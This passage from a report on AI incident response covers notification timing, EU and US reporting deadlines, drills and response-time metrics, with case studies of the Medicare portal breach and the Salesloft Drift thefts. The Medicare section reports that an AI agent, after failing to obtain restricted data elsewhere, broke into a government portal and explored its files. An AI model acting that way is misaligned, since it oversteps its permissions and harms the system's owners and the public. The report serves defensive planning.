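The calculation leaves out how false warnings affect later ones. A retailer that has replaced its keys twice unnecessarily may not hurry the third time. The company can reduce this problem by stating how sure it is and promising when it will send the next update. It can also ask for an easier step first, such as limiting the key to the retailer's own network addresses, and ask for a replacement once it has confirmed the theft.

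An early warning may also alert the attacker. An intruder with 200 keys will notice when the first few stop working and may rush to use the others. This is a reason to warn all the retailers at once instead of in batches over several days. Delaying the warning to watch the intruder could reveal another way the intruder is getting in, but the retailers would bear the harm during the delay, so the company shouldn't make that choice for them without a very good reason.

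The risk of tipping off attackers is mostly a reason not to publish too early. A private message to the people who hold the keys reveals much less than a public post about an unrepaired flaw. Hugging Face, for example, published its disclosure three days after cutting off the agents' access.

### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Although the AI agent was the intruder and the target was an ordinary government website, the case is useful because documents later tabled in parliament show how long the warning took to arrive and what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) compiled a timeline from those documents.

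OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it broke into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia. The table uses Australian time.

| Interval | Length | Who could have shortened it |
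|---|---|---|
| Access on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI, or the agency that runs the portal |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email on 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email to first reading on 11 September | 35.5 hours | The agency |
| First reading to confirmation of the flaw on 15 September | About 4 days | The agency |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the delay between the access and the email as 84 days. It uses the American date for the access and the Australian date for the email, so the true interval was about 83 days.

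OpenAI sent the email to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, uses to collect security tips from the public. Staff were supposed to check it daily, but the email waited more than 24 hours, so they either missed a check or checked at different times each day. The weekend then passed before the security team began validating the report on Monday. According to Bot Mutiny, which relays reporting by the Guardian, the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, although the email of 10 September had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

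OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026)). According to KBC, he also said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so contacted technical counterparts rather than ministers. Liability may also discourage early notice, although Kwon did not give it as a reason. The Legal 500 points out that when an AI system breaks into someone else's network, the organisation that developed or deployed it may be liable too.

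An email to the agency in mid-August would have given other intruders about four weeks less to find the flaw, provided the agency had repaired it as quickly as it did after the actual notice. The flaw let anyone run instructions on the server without a password, and it was still there when the agency's testers confirmed it 88 days after the breach. Earlier notice would not have undone anything the agent did. By OpenAI's account, the agent read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or kept its access.

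Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The company found the breach only because it was reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

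That review has since led OpenAI to inform more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the review covers tests back to November 2025, and that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. Kwon said that in a later breach in New South Wales, real-time monitoring had allowed the company to alert the state government within 48 hours.

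### The legal deadlines

OpenAI described its notice to Australia as voluntary. Elsewhere, several laws set deadlines for reporting incidents, and a company may be subject to more than one. In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, and a separate code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers important sectors such as energy, health and cloud services, and its DORA regulation covers digital resilience in finance. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models.

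| Rule | Who reports | To whom | What starts the clock | Time allowed | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Provider or deployer becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Formally since 2 August 2026, in practice probably from December 2027 |
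| General-purpose AI code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Signatory learns that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary; the legal duty behind it has applied since August 2025 |
| NIS2 | Medium and large organisations in listed sectors, and some smaller ones | National response team or authority | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a month for a final report | Since October 2024, through national laws, some of them late |
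| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Financial supervisor | Classification of the incident as major | 4 hours, and normally no more than 24 hours after awareness | Since January 2025 |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if people are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
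| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | New York State | Learning of a safety incident, or having good reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

The Article 73 deadlines come from the European Commission's *Article 73*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026. The other five rows summarise the rules as of around the start of 2026. Later amendments may have changed those rules, so a company should check the current texts before copying a deadline into its playbook.

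In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so the reporting duty formally already applies. But under the amended Article 111, the Act generally covers a high-risk system that went on the market before those new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Every high-risk system on sale in 2026 went on the market before those dates, so the reporting duty seems to bind almost nobody before December 2027, although a cautious provider might report anyway.

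This makes some of the advice to companies premature. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), a post for the Cloud Security Alliance, presents 2026 as the year the binding framework arrives, so it is not a reliable source for a start date.

Its practical advice is sounder. Meghnagi and colleagues, consultants at Deloitte, suggest working out in advance which reporting rules apply to each AI system. The retailer would find that its customer-support assistant probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act. The leak would instead fall under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has given companies 72 hours after learning of a personal data leak to report it.

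Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one, so a provider doesn't have to finish its investigation before the deadline. During the investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Disabling a tool or revoking a key shouldn't require this notice, but a team that plans to retrain the model or erase its memory should notify them first.

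The AI Act required the Commission to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, almost eight weeks late. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft includes a reporting template. A provider could practise filling it in with an invented incident.

### Whether deadlines limit the damage

Reporting deadlines cannot contain a fast attack, because it may be over before anyone has to report it. The retailer's leak lasted 80 minutes, and Article 73's deadline of 15 days is 270 times as long. DORA's four-hour deadline is three times as long as the leak, and that clock starts only when the firm classifies the incident as major.

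Notification deadlines can do more to reduce harm that continues outside the attacked system. Suppose criminals use the leaked records for fraud at a steady rate over 60 days, and customers can protect themselves as soon as they hear. A warning on day 3 comes before 95% of the fraud, and a warning on day 15 comes before 75%. If most of the fraud happens in the first week, the day-15 warning comes too late to prevent most of it.

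But most of the deadlines in the table are for telling an authority, which may not be able to replace a key or warn a customer. Under Article 73, the authority has another seven days to take appropriate measures, so up to 22 days could pass between the provider learning of the incident and the authority acting. NIS2 and DORA also require firms to tell affected customers in some cases, but don't set a fixed number of hours. A company that wants to limit damage should warn the people who can act before it reports to the authority, or do both at once if it has the staff.

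In the Medicare case, if OpenAI had been required to notify the agency within 24 hours of becoming aware of the breach, and became aware on 12 August, the email would have arrived about 28 days earlier, cutting the 83-day delay by about a third. A 15-day limit would have saved about 14 days. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, because a deadline that starts at awareness does not push companies to detect breaches sooner. It may even discourage them from reviewing their logs, since they would have to report any breach they found.

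Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome it. To shorten the whole delay between an attack and the response, the rule would also need to require monitoring and require that warnings go directly to the organisation that has to act.

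## Rehearsing the response and measuring whether speed helped

A regulator can easily check whether a company reported an incident within 72 hours. It is harder to know in advance whether the retailer could switch off a leaking assistant within five minutes, because the times in its plan are guesses until somebody tries the shutdown.

### Discussion exercises

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an incident talk through an invented one. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes a 60-minute role-play from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, in which players make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. In one scenario, a data scientist finds bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while the tool is assessing a video that could have grave geopolitical consequences. The players have to decide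 whether anyone should still rely on the tool, since there is no intruder to lock out.

Failures like this are common. Brennen cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, of which 95% involved no attacker. The incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before most companies ran assistants that a stranger could hijack through a chat box, so the share without an attacker may be lower now. But Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, expects at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions to come from oversharing, misuse and misguided AI behaviour inside companies, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* (2026). Some of the retailer's exercises should therefore not tell participants whether there is an attacker, because the person who reads a real alert won't know either.

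Brennen also wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before launch. Finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, and the plan covers what to do with the system until then. A tabletop exercise can test this plan in a few minutes. The facilitator announces that the assistant is leaking records and asks who turns off what. If the head of support and the engineer on duty give different answers, the retailer has found a serious fault without harming its customers.

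The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has used tabletop exercises to rehearse cooperation between organisations. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with private companies, held two on AI incidents in 2024 and drew on them for the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, what to include, and what CISA may do with it. This could help a warning reach other companies sooner, but it wouldn't help the retailer turn off its own lookup tool.

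Tabletop exercises don't produce usable response times. A player says "I disable lookups" and the exercise continues, although disabling them in the real system may require a password that only a colleague on holiday knows.

### Drills and unannounced tests

A technical drill operates the real control. For the lookup tool, it could go like this:

1. A tester's script asks the assistant for an invented customer's record once a second.
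2. The person with authority gives the order, and the engineer on duty disables the tool.
3. The script keeps asking, and records the time of the last lookup that succeeds.
4. The engineer turns the tool back on and checks that ordinary lookups work.

Containment takes effect at the last successful lookup, which may come well after the engineer disables the tool. Suppose the control panel shows the tool as disabled after five seconds, but conversations already open keep their old settings for six minutes. At 600 records a minute, that gap could expose up to 3,600 records while everyone believes the leak has stopped.

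The retailer can first run the drill on a copy of the assistant, but a copy may have different permissions and no open conversations, so the retailer should eventually run the drill on the live service. Half an hour without lookups costs $400 by the earlier figure, so a five-minute drill costs about $67, and probably less at night.

A drill for restoring a model takes longer. The team loads the earlier version with its adapters and conversation template, then runs the attack tests and the harmless requests. The team stops timing when the restored system passes both. It may discover that nobody kept one of the files, or that the provider has withdrawn the old version.

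Staff know when a drill is coming, so it doesn't show how quickly they would respond at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. To find out, the retailer needs an unannounced test in which a tester attacks invented records on the live assistant, and the alert, the page, the decision and the switch have to work in sequence. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, recommends regular tests by red teams, who imitate attackers, and measuring how long staff take to detect and respond. One manager should know about the test, be able to call it off, and intercept any message to customers or authorities. Everyone else should treat the alert as real until that manager tells them otherwise, because staff who guess which alerts are tests may dismiss a real attack.

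A few successful tests prove little about rare failures. If one response in 20 is very slow, four tests at random times have an 81% chance of missing the problem, and even twelve have a 54% chance. The retailer should therefore test at the times it worries about most, such as public holidays and shift changes. The results will show whether it still responds slowly at those times, but they won't represent its typical response.

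| Rehearsal | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Disputed authority, missing contacts, gaps in the plan | Whether the controls work, or how long anything takes |
| Technical drill | Whether a control works, and how long it takes | Whether anyone would notice an attack or order the stop |
| Unannounced test | The whole sequence at an inconvenient hour | How staff would cope with an unfamiliar attack lasting days |

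CoSAI also recommends red/blue prompt exercises, in which one side attacks with hostile prompts and the other defends. These suit the retailer well because it can easily repeat them with reworded prompts.

### Five times to record

For each incident and each unannounced test, the retailer should record when every stage began and ended.

| Measure | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Attack begins | First alert or report (the end of D) |
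| Time to acknowledge | First alert or report | The person on duty accepts the page |
| Time to decide | Acknowledgement | Somebody orders containment |
| Time to contain | The order | Harm stops (the end of R) |
| Time to restore | Harm stops | Normal service is back and has passed its tests |

Each measure should be reported as a median and a 95th percentile, the time that only the slowest 5% of cases exceed, so that rare slow responses stay visible.

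The times to acknowledge, decide and contain add up to R for any one incident, but their medians don't necessarily add up to the median R. Suppose that in three incidents acknowledgement took 1, 1 and 60 minutes, and the decision took 60, 1 and 1. Each stage has a median of one minute, but the two stages together took 61, 2 and 61 minutes, so their combined median is 61. The retailer therefore has to calculate R for each incident before taking the median.

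Estimating the 95th percentile requires more incidents than most companies have. With 20 incidents, there is a 36% chance that none of them belongs to the slowest 5%. A company with so few should list its slowest responses individually and explain each one.

### How the figures mislead

Average detection time leaves out attacks that nobody detects. Suppose the retailer caught nine attacks last year, each after two hours, and a new memory monitor then uncovers six more that had each been running for 100 days. The average rises from two hours to 40 days, although the retailer's security has improved. A manager whose bonus depended on that average would have a reason not to buy the monitor.

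Planted attacks can partly correct for this because the tester knows how many there were. If staff catch 14 out of 20, the retailer can count the six misses as slower than the 14 detections. It can still calculate a median, and it should report the 95th percentile as "not detected".

Investigators may also find that an attack started earlier than they thought, or they may never find the start. Mandiant reports that intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access, lasted 393 days on average, while companies typically keep logs for 90 days. A team that counts from the oldest surviving trace of such an intrusion would record about 90 days, less than a quarter of the average. Recording "at least 90 days" would be accurate. Whenever the team revises a start time, it should keep both the old and new figures.

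Closing many easy incidents quickly also improves the average without making serious ones shorter. Suppose a company has ten serious incidents that take five hours each and ten minor ones that take an hour each, for an average of three hours. The next year it also counts 80 trivial alerts that software closes in one minute each. The average falls to 37 minutes and the median to one minute, but the serious incidents still take five hours. The 95th percentile also stays at five hours, but with 280 trivial alerts it would drop to one hour.

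Reporting each severity level separately solves most of this. The company should use the severity that staff assigned when the alert arrived, and keep a record of later changes. Otherwise it could improve the figures for serious incidents by relabelling the slow ones as minor.

### What IBM and Mandiant measured

Companies arguing for a faster response take many of their figures from two annual reports, one from IBM (2026) and the other from Mandiant. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) splits IBM's average breach duration into its two stages, and Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the costs of shorter and longer breaches.

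| | IBM | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 | Targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025 |
| Who did the work | The Ponemon Institute ran the study; IBM sponsored and analysed it | Mandiant, from its own investigations |
| Duration | Mean of 247 days: 183 to identify the breach and 64 to contain it | Median of 14 days before detection, up from 11 |
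| Average cost | $4.99 million | Not measured |
| Cost if under 200 days | $4.32 million | Not measured |
| Cost if over 200 days | $5.65 million | Not measured |

Like CrowdStrike, both companies sell security products or services. Their durations can differ this much without contradicting each other because one is a mean, the other is a median, and the two samples contain different kinds of victims.

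The increase in Mandiant's median from 11 to 14 days doesn't show that defenders got slower. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, links it to attackers' growing skill at evading defences. The report also points to the large number of cases involving espionage or North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. The median for each of those groups was 122 days, so more such cases would raise the overall median even if defenders were as quick as before. In the same year, the share of victims that found the evidence themselves rose from 43% to 52%.

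Mandiant also reports that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and handing its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Like breakout time, the hand-off is only a step towards harm, and Mandiant says the second group sometimes uses its access on its own schedule. The figure is mainly a reason to take minor alerts seriously.

### Why slow breaches might cost more

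The breaches in IBM's study that lasted more than 200 days cost $1.33 million (31%) more on average than the shorter ones. Large and well-hidden breaches tend to cost more and also take longer to find and contain, so the data can't establish SecureWorld's conclusion that the difference is "almost entirely" how quickly the organisation found and closed the gap. They also can't establish the claim in IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) that having less time to respond "directly drives higher losses".

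Suppose that speed made no difference at all. Half of the breaches are small and cost $3.32 million, and half are large and cost $6.65 million, however long they last. If 70% of the small ones and 30% of the large ones end within 200 days, the averages are:

```
under 200 days: 0.7 × 3.32 + 0.3 × 6.65 = $4.32 million
over 200 days:  0.3 × 3.32 + 0.7 × 6.65 = $5.65 million
```

These invented breaches reproduce IBM's gap exactly, although responding faster to any of them would save nothing. Speed may still help in real breaches, but IBM would have found the same two averages even if it didn't.

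The bias could also go in the other direction. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and Mandiant says that attackers notified the victim themselves in 44% of ransomware cases. If such attacks are both quick to discover and expensive, they would make fast detection look less valuable than it is. The true benefit of speed could therefore be larger or smaller than $1.33 million.

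The same difficulty affects IBM's figures for security software that uses AI. Organisations that used it extensively took 215 days and lost $4 million on average, compared with 280 days and $5.93 million for those that used none. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that organisations with better security programmes may be more likely to buy these tools, and may also contain breaches faster for other reasons.

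Some of the link between duration and cost may come from how IBM counts costs. Its total includes detection and escalation, and a longer investigation costs more in staff and consultants. Ending the investigation sooner would save money, but the extra expense isn't harm that the attacker did while the team was slow.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) acknowledges further limits, and Emerging Europe reports most of them for the 2026 edition. The sample is not random, so IBM can't calculate margins of error. The researchers didn't test whether organisations that declined to take part had different costs, and they extrapolated the costs rather than taking them from accounting records. They also believe their sample favours organisations with mature security programmes. Each edition studies a different set of organisations. The 2026 edition left out very large breaches, counting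 only those with roughly 2,600 to 115,000 compromised records.

IBM also converts its average breach cost into an hourly rate of $1,100. Spreading $4.99 million over 247 days gives only about $840 an hour, while spreading it over the 183 days before identification gives a rate closer to IBM's. At $1,100 an hour, the retailer's 80-minute leak would cost less than $1,500, which is hardly plausible for 48,000 exposed records. Most of the cost of a breach doesn't build up at a steady hourly rate, so IBM's figure doesn't measure how much an hour saved is worth.

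IBM reports that breaches through prompt injection cost $5.89 million on average. About 21% of the organisations, or roughly 126, reported an attack on an AI model or application. IBM divides these attacks among several types, so each average may come from only a few dozen cases.

Better evidence would need delays unrelated to the attack, such as a pager failure that held up some alerts and not others. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI systems. The alternative is to estimate how much of the harm in a single incident came after someone could have stopped the attack.

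### The Drift thefts from Salesloft's side

The software company Salesloft sells a chat product called Drift to other businesses. Drift held access tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts, where many companies keep sales contacts and support cases. In August 2025, an intruder used stolen tokens to copy data from hundreds of organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*. The tokens worked without the chat product's model, so the intruder didn't have to fool it.

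| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | An intruder uses Salesloft's account at GitHub, a code-hosting site, and explores the company's systems |
| 8 August | Earliest known activity in customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | The intruder reads some customers' email and tests a Cloudflare token |
| 12 August | The intruder enters Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 17 August | The intruder copies Cloudflare's support cases |
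| 18 August | Last known activity in customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens |
| 23 August | Both companies notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the intruder also had email tokens, and revokes them |

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the start of the thefts to 8 August, which means Salesloft took 12 days to detect and contain them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* later reported the company's finding that the intruder had been in Salesloft's GitHub account since March. Measured from March, the response took between 142 and 172 days. The longer period is a fair measure of how long Salesloft missed the intruder, but the known thefts from customers happened in the last 12 days.

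The end of the incident is also uncertain. The revocation on 20 August covered the Salesforce connection, but Google was still finding and revoking email tokens eight days later. Salesloft's status page *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) records the incident as resolved on 29 October, 70 days after the revocation. Salesloft had already restored the connection by then, but it had to reconcile data with each customer before turning synchronisation back on. A company could defend either 20 August or 29 October as the end of the time to restore.

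The last known theft came two days before the revocation, so the revocation may have prevented very little. Stopping the intruder within two days of the first theft would probably have prevented much more. The following figures are estimates because the published accounts don't show when the intruder robbed each organisation.

| Assumed timing of the thefts | Victims robbed before a two-day stop | Victims spared |
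|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread over ten days | 20% | 80% |
| Half in the first two days | 50% | 50% |
| Mostly after days of exploring, as at Cloudflare | Few | Nearly all |

Stopping the intruder in two days seems feasible in hindsight. The intruder made some of its connections through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. A chat product's servers have little reason to contact Salesforce that way, so an alert for Tor connections could have fired early on if Salesloft or Salesforce had set one up beforehand. Salesloft says it has since improved its logging to detect threats better, which suggests that its logging in August may have been inadequate.

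### The same attack at Cloudflare

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare reconstructed what an intruder did in its Salesforce account. The first sign was an attempt to test a token at 11:51 on 9 August. Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) reports that the intruder got in three days later. The intruder explored over the following days, then on 17 August exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, according to Salesforce Ben.

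The estimated loss due to delay depends on which event could have raised the alarm. If the export had triggered the alert, even a ten-minute response would have saved nothing. If the first login on 12 August had triggered it and Cloudflare had cut off access within a day, the intruder could not have copied the cases, and practically all of the text would have been saved. The intruder would still have seen whatever its early queries returned.

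The problem was therefore detection rather than response. Cloudflare had a record of the login, which it could reconstruct afterwards, but the intruder used a valid credential belonging to a service that Cloudflare had approved. It is uncertain whether anyone could have recognised the intrusion on the day. A limit on how much data Drift could export might have been more dependable than detection.

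The usual formula also fails on Cloudflare's timeline. Salesloft's revocation cut off access on 20 August, but Cloudflare first heard of the attack on 23 August, so R for this theft was minus three days. A spreadsheet might reject that value or, worse, average it with the others, making the team look faster than it was.

The warning still mattered because the stolen data included 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which let software use Cloudflare's services. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* reports that the company replaced all of them and found no suspicious use. For at least six days, the intruder held tokens that Cloudflare didn't know were stolen. An earlier notice would have shortened that period, although it apparently would not have prevented any harm.

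Some affected companies got no notice. Elastic, a software company that uses Drift, began investigating after the public disclosure on 26 August and found that one of its email accounts was exposed. If it had waited for a notice, it might have recorded no incident, and its average detection time would have looked better.

### A checklist for an outside reviewer

Brennen lists nine topics for an AI incident response policy, including who makes decisions, how staff verify an incident and when to watch an attacker instead of intervening. A company can cover all nine in a document without being able to stop an attack, so the reviewer should ask for evidence that somebody has carried out the plan. The reviewer should also choose which incident files to open and which control to test.

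| Question | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Can someone order a stop at any hour? | The log of an unannounced test at night or on a weekend, from first alert to order |
| Do the controls work? | A drill on the live system, with the time of the order and of the last harmful action that succeeded |
| Does monitoring catch attacks? | A full list of planted attacks, including those that staff missed |
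| Are the reported times honest? | Original timestamps for each incident, with the first severity rating and every later revision |
| Did the company define a feasible response in advance? | A dated document from before the incident, naming the mechanism that would achieve it |
| Can the company restore a clean system? | A timed restoration, with results for both attack attempts and harmless requests |
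| Can investigators find the start of a slow attack? | Records from a year ago, which staff retrieve while the reviewer watches |
| Can the company cut off a supplier? | A list of the keys each supplier holds, and the log of a drill that revoked one |
| Does the company fix what it finds? | An owner and a deadline for each fix, and a repeat test that passed |
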